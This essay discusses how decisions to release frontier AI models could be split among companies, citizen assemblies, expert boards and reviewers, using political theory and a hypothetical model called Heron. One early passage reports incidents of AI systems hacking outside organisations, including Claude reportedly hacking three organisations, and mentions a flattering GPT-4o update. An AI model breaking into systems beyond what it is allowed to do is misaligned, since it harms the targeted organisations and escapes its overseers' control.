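# Dividing authority over frontier AI releases among assemblies, expert boards and reviewers

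## What a release decision contains and who takes part in it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build these models, and releasing one means making it available to people outside the team that built it. For each model, somebody has to decide whether to release it, to whom, and on what terms. A release can bring large benefits in medicine, scientific research and office work. It can also do harm on a similar scale, because a model that finds weaknesses in a company's own network will also find them in other people's networks.

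A fairly small number of for-profit firms have made most release decisions for highly capable models, weighing commercial incentives and emerging norms largely in private, according to Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, written jointly by people from AI laboratories, universities and civil society, called these decisions value judgments because the people who make them work from imperfect information and differ in how much risk they will tolerate. If that is right, technical knowledge alone cannot settle who should decide. The paper left open who should take part, what criteria they should use and how much authority they should have.

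### Forms of release and what a company can take back

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. Four forms matter most for the division of authority: internal use, access for selected partners, paid access over the internet, and downloadable weights. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and everyone else has to go through a company that has them.

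In internal use, a company's own staff use a model. One example is an unreleased Anthropic model labelled Model 2, discussed in *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi (2026). It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. A company can switch off an internal model at any time, but it cannot undo what the model has already done. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, and the incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* support this. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. The same month, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that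 its model Claude had hacked three organisations.

A company can extend access to selected partners while still running the model on its own computers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) argues for starting with few users because the company can then update or shut down every running copy with little disruption, and a flaw that surfaces early does less damage. A company can also stage a release by model size. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months of 2019, while its staff and outside partners studied possible harms.

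With paid access over the internet, anyone who signs up can use the model through a chat page or an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the company's computers. The weights stay with the company, so it can watch for misuse, close an account or replace the model for everybody at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version.

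OpenAI could not withdraw or repair every copy of gpt-oss-120b after publishing its weights in August 2025. Users were downloading the model more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Each download puts a complete working copy on a machine that the developer does not control, and the copy can run without ever contacting the developer again. Hosting sites can delete their own copies, and this stops many casual users, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, but anyone who kept the file can still run it and pass it on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that an update to an open-weight model helps only where other developers choose to install it. Users can also retrain the model on new examples until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

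Limiting downloads to approved people is a weak barrier, because any one of them can forward the file. Even a company that intends to wait before releasing a model's weights may lose control of the timing. Solaiman reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and that the weights leaked 12 days later. Theft of the weights would have the same effect on any hosted model, although according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no publicly known, confirmed cases up to December 2025.

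Many users also want open weights to be permanent. A small laboratory with its own copy can study the model closely, adapt it to a minority language and keep sensitive data on its own machines. Bateman and colleagues, writing in July 2024, saw no compelling evidence that any major company had published an open model that it clearly should have withheld. They called that judgment tentative, and the best open models have since come to within a year of the leading closed ones. Permanence bears on the division of authority because, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes, every step before a release matters more when nobody can take it back.

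Most releases mix these forms. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposes that companies make sixteen separate decisions about each model, one for each combination of four styles of access (chat, ordinary API, an API that lets users retrain the model, and downloadable weights) and four groups of users (governments, trusted auditors and partners, researchers, and the public). Companies would commit beforehand to conditions for widening or withdrawing each kind of access, and would take special care over any kind they could not withdraw.

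### The powers inside the decision

Each of those sixteen decisions has stages, and different people can control different stages. The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, supply a useful starting point. They wanted to explain why large companies, partnerships and charities survive although the people who run them do not bear most of the financial results. They divided a decision into four steps:

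- initiation, in which someone generates a proposal;
- ratification, in which someone chooses which proposals go ahead;
- implementation, in which someone carries them out;
- monitoring, in which someone measures how well the decision makers performed and rewards them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen grouped initiation and implementation, which usually fall to the same people, as decision management, and ratification and monitoring as decision control. They hypothesised that organisations whose managers do not bear the main financial consequences of their decisions survive by separating management from control, so that no individual has exclusive rights to both over the same decision. They allowed an exception for small firms in which one or a few people have all the relevant knowledge. Letting those people both propose and ratify decisions is efficient, provided that they also own the firm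 and so bear the losses from their mistakes.

The exception does not fit AI well because Fama and Jensen were concerned with investors, who have a claim on whatever money is left after a firm has paid everyone else. A founder who owns an AI company outright would qualify for the exception, yet would pay for only part of the damage if a released model helped someone attack a hospital. A board can likewise check its managers carefully on the shareholders' behalf and still approve a release that harms other people. The case for separating the powers therefore applies more widely in AI than in the firms Fama and Jensen studied, and the people in control need to answer to more people than the investors.

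Fama and Jensen's four steps also leave out much of the work in a release decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the stages of established risk-management standards. Under these standards, an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies the risks, gathers information about them, compares the results with the criteria, and reduces the risk until it is acceptable. Adding that work and the means of correcting a decision afterwards to the four steps gives nine decision rights, each a defined power over one part of the decision.

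| Decision right | What its holder may do | Nearest step in Fama and Jensen |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the process | Propose a release, its form and its date | Initiation |
| Setting the standard | Fix in advance how much risk is acceptable and what counts as proof | None; it precedes the proposal |
| Gathering evidence | Choose the tests and run them | None; it prepares ratification |
| Judging the evidence | Say whether the results meet the standard | Part of ratification |
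| Approving | Permit the release | Ratification |
| Stopping | Halt a release, without the power to order one | A refusal to ratify, or an interruption of implementation |
| Attaching conditions | Limit users, features or dates | Part of ratification |
| Hearing appeals | Reopen a decision when someone it affects objects | None |
| Withdrawing the model | Cut off or replace a model already in use | A new decision, with all four steps again |

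Two of these rights are easy to overlook: setting the standard and setting conditions. Whoever sets the standard may decide a case long before the model exists. Conditions can also leave wide discretion to whoever applies them. Kembery and Reed pointed out that OpenAI's safety framework of the time provided for restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for trust, so the real choice fell to whoever drew up the list. That need not be the company; *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would have regulators run the tiers of access. Who holds the right to approve can also depend on a model's risk. Under its published rules, NVIDIA scores models from one to five for risk; a model at level four needs approval from a business unit leader, and a model at level five needs it from an independent committee.

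### Three kinds of body

Three kinds of body other than executives and governments could hold some of these rights. They differ in size and in how long their members serve, and each may have anything from the right to advise to the right to make the final decision.

A large assembly has about a hundred members or more, who are either citizens chosen by lot (sortition) or delegates of the groups that a release affects. When a release depends on how much risk people will accept, a hundred people from different walks of life can address that question better than a few engineers can. However, informing every member takes a lot of work. Fama and Jensen noticed this problem even in law and accounting firms, where the partners are all experts. When a firm has many partners, it is inefficient for each to help ratify every decision, so they delegate to a committee.

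An expert board is a standing body of roughly five to fifteen people with relevant knowledge or experience. It can question technical evidence closely, and its members remember earlier cases. Its weakness is that it depends on insiders for information. Fama and Jensen thought it natural for managers to be the most influential members of company boards, because managers have detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on. That advantage makes it harder for a board to check those managers.

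Rotating reviewers are individuals or small teams who examine one case, or serve for one period, and are then replaced. They have little time to grow close to the company, which protects them from capture, where those being overseen gradually come to steer their overseer. But each new reviewer has to learn how the company and its models work, and may leave soon after learning it.

### One model and the people who decide on it

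Suppose a company has trained a model, Heron, and its head of products proposes to sell access over the internet from 1 March. The proposal already narrows the debate, because everyone will now argue about March and few will think to ask about September. The standard for judging the proposal dates from two years earlier, when an assembly of 120 citizens advised that no public model should give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The company's directors wrote that advice into its safety framework, the published rules by which it tests models and decides whether to release them.

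The company's own testers and three outside reviewers gather the evidence. The reviewers, who will hand over to another team for the next model, have ten days and spend eight of them on biology. An expert board of nine then judges the results. It finds that Heron meets the standard on biology but cannot tell whether it does on hacking. The chief executive approves the release anyway, as the rules allow. The head of security, who can halt a release but cannot order one, refuses to let it start. They agree to go ahead on the condition that only verified security firms may use Heron's network-probing tools for the first two months. A university laboratory that the company has left off the list appeals to the expert board and wins a place.

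In April a customer finds a way round the restriction. The regulator orders the company to withdraw the tools, and that evening the company's engineers switch them off for everybody. If the company had published the weights, the engineers could have switched the tools off only on the company's own servers.

The chief executive could truthfully claim to have decided on Heron. The head of products, who chose the date, could claim the same with some justice, as could the reviewers who left hacking almost untested and the head of security who secured the condition. A law that only transferred the chief executive's sign-off to an outside board would leave most of these choices with the people who made them.

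### Who decides in December 2026

At present companies decide whether to release a model, outsiders test it, and governments intervene case by case. OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September, and on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In both cases the company's own executives and committees made the choice. Outside testers often depend on an invitation. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic at the company's request (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A voluntary accord that six company leaders signed with President Trump on 29 September provides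 for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The White House had also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, without publishing it (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Governments sometimes step in, as in the model shutdown of June 2026. In the United States, however, OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build a data centre than to release the model it produces (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*).

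## Why political theory limits and divides authority

Political philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether to concentrate power or divide it. They wrote about kings, senates and parliaments, but much of their reasoning also applies to companies, because people with power are tempted to misuse it and few of them judge their own case well. Later philosophers asked who should hold each power once a constitution has divided authority, and they disagree more than the earlier writers do.

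### Mixed government

In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle asked whether supreme power in a city should belong to the many, the rich, the good or one excellent man, and found something wrong with every answer. He thought that ordinary people together may judge better than a few good men, just as a feast many people contribute to can be better than a dinner one person pays for. He did not want to give them the highest offices, because their folly might lead them into error, but he warned that a state that shuts many poor men out of office will be full of enemies. His compromise was to let them elect officials and hold those officials to account.

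Aristotle considered the objection that only a doctor can judge a doctor. He replied that some arts have other good judges. He said the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and the guest judges a dinner better than the cook. This reply works well for an AI model's usefulness, which users can see for themselves, but less well for a dangerous ability that shows up only under expert testing.

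As a practical constitution, Aristotle proposed a blend of oligarchy, in which the rich rule, and democracy, in which the poor rule. A lawgiver could adopt rules from both systems, fining rich men who fail to serve as judges and paying poor men who do serve. He could choose a rule between the two, such as a moderate property qualification. Or he could combine part of each system's rules, electing officials as oligarchies did but requiring no property, as in democracies. Aristotle thought the blend was sound if no class wanted a different constitution.

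The Greek historian Polybius, writing in the second century BC, favored mixed government for another reason. He believed that every simple form of government decays from within: kingship turns into despotism, aristocracy into oligarchy, and democracy into mob violence. He attributed Rome's strength to three parts of government that depended on one another, though he still expected Rome to decline eventually. The consuls commanded the armies but relied on the senate for food and pay, and on the people to ratify treaties. The senate ran the treasury, but a single tribune, an official answerable to the people, could stop it from meeting. The people passed the laws, but many of them lived off public contracts whose terms the senate could ease.

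In Polybius's account of Rome, the people, senate and consuls could restrain one another because each controlled something the others needed. A citizens' assembly, an expert board and a company's executives somewhat resemble these three bodies. But an assembly that can only send recommendations to an AI company controls nothing the company needs, so Polybius would have had little reason to expect it to restrain anyone.

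### Power held on trust

The English philosopher John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise* (1689) that political power is limited by its purpose. Without a government, he wrote, everyone is the judge in their own case, so people set up a legislature to escape that condition and protect their lives, liberty and property. They cannot give it more power than they have themselves. Since nobody has arbitrary power over another person's life, the legislature cannot have it either, and it must govern by published, standing laws instead of sudden decrees. Locke thought even absolute power was limited in this way. A general may order a soldier to almost certain death, because the army's survival depends on obedience, but may not take a penny of the soldier's money, because that does not serve the same purpose.

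In section 141, Locke added that legislators may not pass their power on. The people authorised them "to make Laws, and not to make Legislators", so nobody else's rules can bind the people. On this view, a parliament could have an expert board check AI models against a standard, but could not let the board write the standard. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. A legislature that forbids "unacceptable risk" and leaves the rest to a board has delegated nearly all the important decisions, and modern legislatures often do this.

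Locke also worried that members of a permanent assembly might come to think their interests differ from everyone else's, and so enrich themselves. He saw less danger where members go home after serving and live under the laws they made. The same reasoning favours fixed terms for anyone who oversees AI companies.

### Separating powers and partly blending them

The separation of powers divides authority by type of work, whereas mixed government divides it among classes of people. Its best-known advocate was the French judge Montesquieu, who wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that everyone who has power tends to push it as far as it will go, so a constitution must set power against power. He distinguished making laws, carrying them out and judging cases under them. A ruler who both makes and carries out laws can make tyrannical laws to enforce them tyrannically, and a judge who also makes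 the law can decide a case however he likes. An AI company that writes its own safety standard, releases the model and judges the test results does all three kinds of work, so it can relax the standard if a model narrowly fails.

Separate offices are not enough to divide power if the same kind of people fill them. Montesquieu pointed to Venice, which had one council for making laws, another for carrying them out and a third for judging. Because nobles sat on all three, he considered them almost a single power. Three committees drawn from one AI company's senior staff would have the same defect.

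Montesquieu wanted courts drawn from the people that sat only as long as a case required, so that citizens would fear the office and not the person in it. He also insisted that judgments follow the letter of the law, because otherwise people could not know their obligations. Rotating reviewers of AI models would fit this scheme if every team applied the same standard.

In 1788, critics of the proposed American constitution complained that it mixed legislative, executive and judicial powers. James Madison, defending it in *The Federalist 47*, agreed that all powers in the same hands, "whether of one, a few, or many", amount to tyranny. By that reasoning, an assembly of a thousand citizens with all nine decision rights would be as objectionable as a chief executive with all nine. But Madison read Montesquieu as objecting only when the same hands hold the whole of two powers. Partial sharing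 was acceptable, and in *The Federalist 48* he called it necessary, because a department with no share in another's work cannot control it. The right to stop a release is a partial share of this kind.

*The Federalist 51* explains how to keep such a division in place. Each department should have as little say as possible in appointing the others' members, and none should depend on another for its pay. Officials also need the legal means and a personal motive to resist encroachment, or in Madison's words, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A head of security who can halt a release is in a weak position by these rules if the chief executive sets her salary and can dismiss her.

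Madison made an exception for judges because they need special qualifications, so they should be appointed by whichever method finds the best people, and because permanent tenure soon frees them from any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. A company that chooses the members of its own expert board could appeal to this exception only if it could not remove them. Madison also doubted that an absolute veto would be enough to protect a weak office, because the officeholder might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

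Madison and Montesquieu argued from history and from their view of human nature, and later history supports them unevenly. Many stable democracies have parliamentary systems, in which the legislative majority also chooses the government, but almost all modern democracies keep their courts separate from both. For AI releases, the case for an independent judge of the evidence is therefore stronger than the case for dividing every other right.

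### How many people should decide

Critics also objected that the proposed House of Representatives, with 65 members, was too small to be trusted with so much power. Madison replied in *The Federalist 55* that an assembly can be too small or too large and that nobody can calculate the right number. State assemblies ranged from 21 representatives in Delaware to between three and four hundred in Massachusetts. He argued that sixty or seventy people may deserve more trust than six or seven, but that six or seven hundred are not proportionally better, and that with six or seven thousand the reasoning reverses. In his view, an assembly needs enough members to allow free discussion and make conspiracy difficult, but beyond some limit it becomes a crowd. He thought this would have happened in Athens even if every citizen had been a Socrates.

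*The Federalist 58* argues that the larger an assembly is, the fewer people actually direct it. Madison believed that a larger body contains a greater proportion of poorly informed members, whom a few good speakers can sway. He thought an assembly needs enough members for safety, local knowledge and sympathy with the whole society, but that each member beyond that works against the purpose of enlarging it. The assembly looks more democratic while a smaller and often more secret group runs it.

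One step of this argument is weaker for an assembly chosen by lot, because the expected proportion of well-informed members is the same in a random group of 50 as in one of 500. Members of a larger body do get less time to speak. In twelve hours of debate, each member of a nine-person board can speak for 80 minutes, and each member of a 120-person assembly for six. Whoever sets the agenda and chooses the speakers will therefore have more influence in the assembly, unless the organisers break it into smaller groups.

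A small board is easier to win over, a weakness that worried Madison's critics. A company that wants a majority on a board of nine needs only five votes, and it knows who the members are. The political theorist Samuel Bagg supports random selection partly because it makes this harder, since nobody can cultivate the members in advance.

Madison also opposed requiring more than a simple majority. He conceded that such a rule could protect particular interests and hinder hasty measures, but argued that it would let a minority block laws that justice required, or demand favours for its consent. He saw inaction as the usual danger. Releasing an AI system and withholding it can both do serious harm, so his objection does not settle which decision should need the larger majority. Condorcet, and later James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, treated such questions more mathematically.

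### Tests for who should hold a power

Suppose Heron 2, a successor to Heron, can find unknown flaws in the software of hospitals and power companies and write programs that exploit them. Security teams want the model to repair their own systems, but criminals would also want it. The company could keep it for internal use, share it with selected defenders, sell access to everyone or publish the weights.

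In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Dahl offered three criteria by which a reasonable person might accept a way of making decisions. Personal choice is whether the decision matches what that person would have chosen. Competence is whether the decision-maker has the necessary knowledge or skill. Economy is whether the procedure is worth the time and attention it takes. Dahl expected people to weigh the three differently for different decisions.

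Many people would want a personal say over Heron 2, because an attack might close their hospital. They would disagree, so the closest they could get to personal choice is a majority vote, either their own or their delegates'. Competence is a reason to let security experts decide. Economy is a reason for almost nobody to spend a week studying the model, especially if several companies each finish several models a year. One compromise is to have a broad group set the acceptable level of risk every few years and a small group apply it to each model.

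Dahl also examined the idea that everyone affected by a decision should help make it. He found it attractive but hard to apply, since each decision affects a different set of people and would need its own electorate. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey go further and propose that power should be proportional to stakes, meaning how much a person stands to gain or lose. Strong feelings about an issue do not entitle anyone to extra power. They think equal votes are right when people's stakes are roughly equal, as they usually are in a general election.

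In its simplest form, each group's share of the votes is its stake divided by the sum of all the stakes. If patients and hospitals had a stake of 5 in Heron 2, other businesses 3 and the company's shareholders 2, patients and hospitals would have half the votes, other businesses 30% and shareholders 20%. Choosing the stakes is hard, because somebody has to compare a tiny chance of death for millions of patients with a likely profit for a few thousand shareholders, and whoever does so largely decides the case.

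Supporters of this approach disagree about the weights. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's method and defend weighting each person's vote only by how much the decision affects them, regardless of their power over others. A deeper objection is that unequal votes create a hierarchy. The philosophers Niko Kolodny and Elizabeth Anderson, who think of equality as a relationship between people, hold that everyone with a vote should have an equal one. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* disputes this when people's stakes differ. The objection seems weaker for AI releases if the weights change with every model. Hospitals might have most of the votes on a model that can hack and few on one that generates music, so no group would permanently outrank the others.

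Subsidiarity is the principle that a decision belongs with the smallest or most local body that can handle it adequately. It has roots in Catholic social teaching, and the European Union's treaties use it to decide when the Union may act in place of its member states. One reason for it is that, as Montesquieu remarked, people know the needs of their own town better than those of other places.

Under subsidiarity, a hospital would decide whether to use Heron 2, and the company would decide its price and ordinary features. Whether the company should also decide on the release depends on the form of release. It could decide on a release to twenty selected defenders, because it can monitor them and cut off their access. Publishing the weights would call for a decision at national or even international level, because neither the company nor any single government can protect foreign hospitals from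 copies. The two sides could still disagree about whether the company can handle a sale to the general public.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a person normally has legitimate authority over someone else if following that person's orders would help the other act on the reasons that already apply to him better than relying on his own judgment would. Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Authority of this kind covers only some people on some subjects. As a result, according to Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, many states have some authority based on coordination, consent or expertise, but none has it over everyone on everything, which leaves what he calls "authority gaps".

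The makers of Heron 2 already have a strong reason not to help someone attack a hospital. If an outside board predicts such attacks better than they do, they should follow the board's decisions on hacking, though not on price or the model's political opinions. A regulator could also have authority without knowing more than the companies. Suppose each of four companies would hold back a model capable of hacking, but only if the other three did. A rule that applies to all four lets each do what it already had reason to do.

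A company whose own security team is more expert than the board has no reason to obey it under Raz's test if the board's claim to authority rests on expertise alone. But if the law exempted every firm that considers itself wiser, any firm could escape it. Marmor (2005), in *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, offers a different basis for authority. He argues that fairness is part of what makes an authority legitimate and that in politics fairness requires an equal distribution of power. A board that is usually right could still lack legitimacy if the people affected by its mistakes had no share in setting it up.

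Thomas Christiano, in *The Rule of the Many* (1996), proposed a division of labour in which citizens choose their society's aims while officials and experts work out the means. Citizens might decide that keeping hospitals running matters more than repairing commercial software quickly. Experts would then compare ways to keep them running, such as giving Heron 2 to hospital security teams three months before anyone else.

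Aims and means cannot always be separated. Suppose the experts find that an early release would help 10,000 firms repair their systems but expose 50 hospitals that install updates slowly. The citizens said which aim mattered more, but not how much of one they would give up for the other, and they could not have foreseen every such trade-off. If the experts settle it themselves, they are choosing aims. Christiano's division therefore works best when the experts can ask the citizens, though this takes time and gives up some of Dahl's economy.

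### Where the tests conflict

The sharpest conflict is between stakes and competence. A patient on a ventilator has an enormous stake in Heron 2 but may know nothing about software. The company's best tester knows a great deal but bears little of the harm and may own shares that rise on release. Subsidiarity also conflicts with stakes, because leaving a decision to the company, or even to its government, excludes people in other countries whom it could harm. Raz's test and Marmor's give different results whenever the public had no part in choosing the most reliable judge.

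Dividing the decision rights removes some of these conflicts. People with much at stake can set the standard and bring appeals, experts can judge the evidence, and the company can propose a release and handle the details. But suppose the standard allows at most a 5% chance of a serious attack in the first year, and the experts estimate the chance at between 2% and 10%. Approving the model means accepting a risk that may be twice the limit, while refusing it means leaving flaws unrepaired because of an uncertain estimate. More expertise may not narrow the range in time, and the standard has no rule for this uncertainty. Whoever has the final say must therefore judge both values and evidence, and the tests still conflict over that decision.

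### Rule by the knowledgeable

Some philosophers would give that judgment to the people who know most. Jason Brennan defends such a system, known as epistocracy, in *Against Democracy* (2016). He starts from the intuition that it seems wrong to enforce a jury's verdict if the jurors ignored the evidence or convicted the defendant because they disliked him. He generalises this into the principle that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or seriously damage their prospects, through a decision made by an incompetent body, or made incompetently or in bad faith. He argues that ordinary electorates often fail this test. One alternative he discusses is a council of people who have passed a demanding examination and who may strike down laws but not make them.

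The argument has force for Heron 2 because a careless decision could kill patients, and they seem to have as good a claim to competent judges as a defendant does. But Brennan's principle applies to how people decide as well as to what they know. A board of brilliant engineers who skimmed the test results, or who hoped for jobs at the company, would violate it too.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund grants that some people know better than others, even about what is right, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. He argues that a justification of political power must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people will dispute any method of picking out the wise. He adds that an educated group may share biases, rooted in its members' class or race, that cancel the benefit of their education, and that one can reasonably suspect such biases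 without being able to name them. His defense of democracy also rests on more than fairness, since he requires a procedure to do better than chance at finding good decisions.

A defender of Brennan can answer that majorities also rule over people who reasonably object, so the demand for justification counts against majority rule too. For AI, much depends on whether anyone can check the claim to expertise. An examiner can plant flaws in a test network and see which candidates find them, and it would be hard to reasonably deny that those who succeed are better judges of Heron 2's hacking skill. No similar test exists for judging how much danger a society should accept in return for faster software repairs. Brennan's case is therefore stronger than Estlund's for judging the evidence but weaker for setting the standard of acceptable danger.

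### Do these principles apply to a company's product?

One view is that the reasons for limiting a state's authority do not apply to a company releasing an AI model. A state commands everyone in its territory, can imprison those who disobey and is hard to leave, whereas people can decline a company's product or choose a competitor's. Car manufacturers, for example, do not need a public vote to sell a new model. The company's owners also paid to develop the product, and Locke denied that a government may take people's property without their consent, although he accepted taxes approved by a majority of their representatives and laws regulating property. On this view, the company should decide, within limits that the legislature sets for everyone. Supporters can add that a state with a say in every release would also have a say in which software people may write and share, and that this is the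 kind of concentrated power Madison feared.

The other answer is that the public-private distinction matters less than it seems. Madison thought the policy of setting rival interests against each other ran through all human affairs, "private as well as public". Dahl argued in *After the Revolution?* that treating a giant corporation as purely private is misleading when its leaders' decisions affect so many people. The patient in the hospital never had the chance to decline Heron 2. She is subject to a decision she did not make and may be unable to challenge, which was Locke's complaint against absolute rulers. She could sue after an attack, but she would have to prove which model the attacker had used, and the company might not have enough money to compensate everyone harmed.

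Both sides are partly right, because the principles rest on different grounds. The arguments about temptation, judging one's own case and depending on others for pay apply to any organisation, and Fama and Jensen reached a similar conclusion about ordinary firms without mentioning democracy. These arguments are enough to justify keeping the people who test a model independent of the people who sell it. Giving the public a share in approval needs a stronger justification. The release must put people who cannot refuse it at serious risk, and the courts must be unable to remedy the harm afterwards. Publishing the weights of Heron 2 would meet both conditions, unlike releasing a model that only corrects spelling.

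## Grades of power, from giving advice to deciding

Suppose two AI companies each draw 120 citizens by lot, show them the same evidence about a model and ask whether to release it. One company treats the answer as advice, and the other has signed a contract to obey it. Only the second assembly controls whether the model is released. The two assemblies differ in their grade of authority, which is how much a body's output binds others.

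### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scale of this kind comes from American city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, drew on federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, where officials used the word "participation" for very different arrangements. She sorted these into eight rungs by how much power citizens had over the result:

- Manipulation and therapy, which she did not count as participation. Officials put residents on committees to win their support, or treat their complaints as a fault in the residents.
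- Informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism. Residents hear the plans, give their opinions, or hold a few seats on a board that can outvote them.
- Partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Residents bargain with officials, hold most of the seats, or run the programme.

Arnstein's examples show how little influence consultation can give people. In New Haven, officials told an angry crowd that by attending the meeting they were participating in planning, then asked for a show of hands on a health clinic. One observer thought this was like asking who favours motherhood. Consultation went better in Denver, where planners had assumed that people overcharged by local shops needed lessons in shopping. Residents explained that the same shops gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

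Advice worked in Denver because it gave the planners a fact they lacked and had no reason to resist. An AI company might likewise welcome a hospital's warning that the hospital installs updates slowly. The grade of authority matters when advice would cost the company three months of sales, because the company then has much less reason to welcome it.

Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and thought the real world might have 150 rungs. A bigger problem with applying it to AI is that she treated more power for citizens as an improvement. That is reasonable in deciding where to put playgrounds, but less so in judging whether a model can break into a hospital's network.

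### The six Democracy Levels

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, designed a scale for AI, partly inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars. A driver hands control to the car in steps, and in the same way a company or regulator that can decide alone hands control to a democratic process, usually one with members chosen by lot. Applied to Heron 2, the model that finds and exploits flaws in software, the six levels work like this:

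- **Level 0, unilateral.** The company decides alone whether to release the model.
- **Level 1, informing.** The company consults an assembly when it wants to, chooses the question and interprets the answer as it likes.
- **Level 2, specifying.** The assembly writes a decision complete enough to carry out, such as "hospital security teams first, everyone else after three months". The decision takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand.
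- **Level 3, binding.** The company has no veto. It can decline only if a procedure set up in advance finds the decision infeasible, for example because it is illegal.
- **Level 4, automatically triggered.** The company commits itself beforehand to a binding process whenever some condition occurs, such as a model reaching a certain score on a hacking test.
- **Level 5, self-governing.** Several bodies that check one another also decide when reviews happen and how to run them.

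At level 1, the advice has no effect unless the company adopts it. Level 2 reverses this default, so the decision applies unless the company takes a formal step to escape it. At level 3, the company must obey any assembly it convenes, but it can avoid an unwelcome answer by never convening one, which level 4 prevents.

A company can use different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues write that decisions about releasing a new model might be at level 2, and those about the model spec, the document that sets out how a model should behave, at level 4. They offer this only as an illustration, but there are reasons to support it. Citizens can discuss how a model should handle questions about politics without seeing confidential test results, and the company can change a rule that works badly. A release decision depends much more on technical evidence, and the company may know of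 a danger that the assembly has missed.

A level 2 veto protects the public if the company uses it to hold back a model that the assembly has approved. The company could also use it to release a model that the assembly has rejected. A safer version would let the company overrule the assembly's approvals but not its rejections.

### When a body is ready for more power

Giving a poor process more power only binds the company to poor decisions, so Ovadya and colleagues also propose three groups of tests for whether a process is good enough.

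Process quality covers the assembly's work. Its members should represent the population, have the important information and reason about it together. Their decision should be specific enough to act on, the process should withstand manipulation, and outsiders should be able to follow what happened. Delegation concerns the company, which must be willing and legally and technically able to bind itself, and must fit the process into its operations. Trust covers whether the public knows about the process, takes part in it and accepts it, and whether watchdogs can hold the company to its promises. An evaluator records the answers on a "system card" and concludes with the highest level of power the process can be trusted with.

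In one of Arnstein's cases, a neighbourhood council with no technical advisers of its own endorsed a new welfare centre. It realised only after the opening that the centre did little but refer people to the same agencies across town. An assembly that learns about Heron 2 only from the company's staff similarly lacks independent information, however representative it is, and should probably stay at level 1 until it can hire its own experts.

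Some of the improvements take little effort. Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's 2023 exercise, which collected principles for a model from the public, at level 1. They think it could have reached level 2 if the company had fixed in advance how it would accept or reject the results. The tests have no pass mark, so much depends on the evaluator's judgment. A company that fills in the card itself can keep any assembly at level 1 by judging it unready, so someone else should do the evaluation.

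### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, funds an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about what users may post. According to Meta's *Oversight Board* (2024), the board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not. Meta promises only to consider these and reply publicly. Ovadya and colleagues therefore place the board at level 4 on posts and level 1 on policy opinions. They add that the board was not designed to be democratically representative.

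Both grades appear in the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026). In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an apparently AI-generated video of a Scottish councillor making offensive remarks about refugees. She and another person reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed the reports or the later appeals. When the board took up the case, Meta concluded that the video broke no rules. The board overruled Meta on 17 September 2026 and required it to remove the video. It could not order Meta to change its policies on deepfakes, so it recommended wider use of warning labels and heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share harmful deepfakes. Constantin (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the board ordered two removals and made nine recommendations in its rulings on this video and one other deepfake.

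The binding ruling came ten months after the user posted the video. If a body took that long to rule on an AI release, the company would often have replaced the model already.

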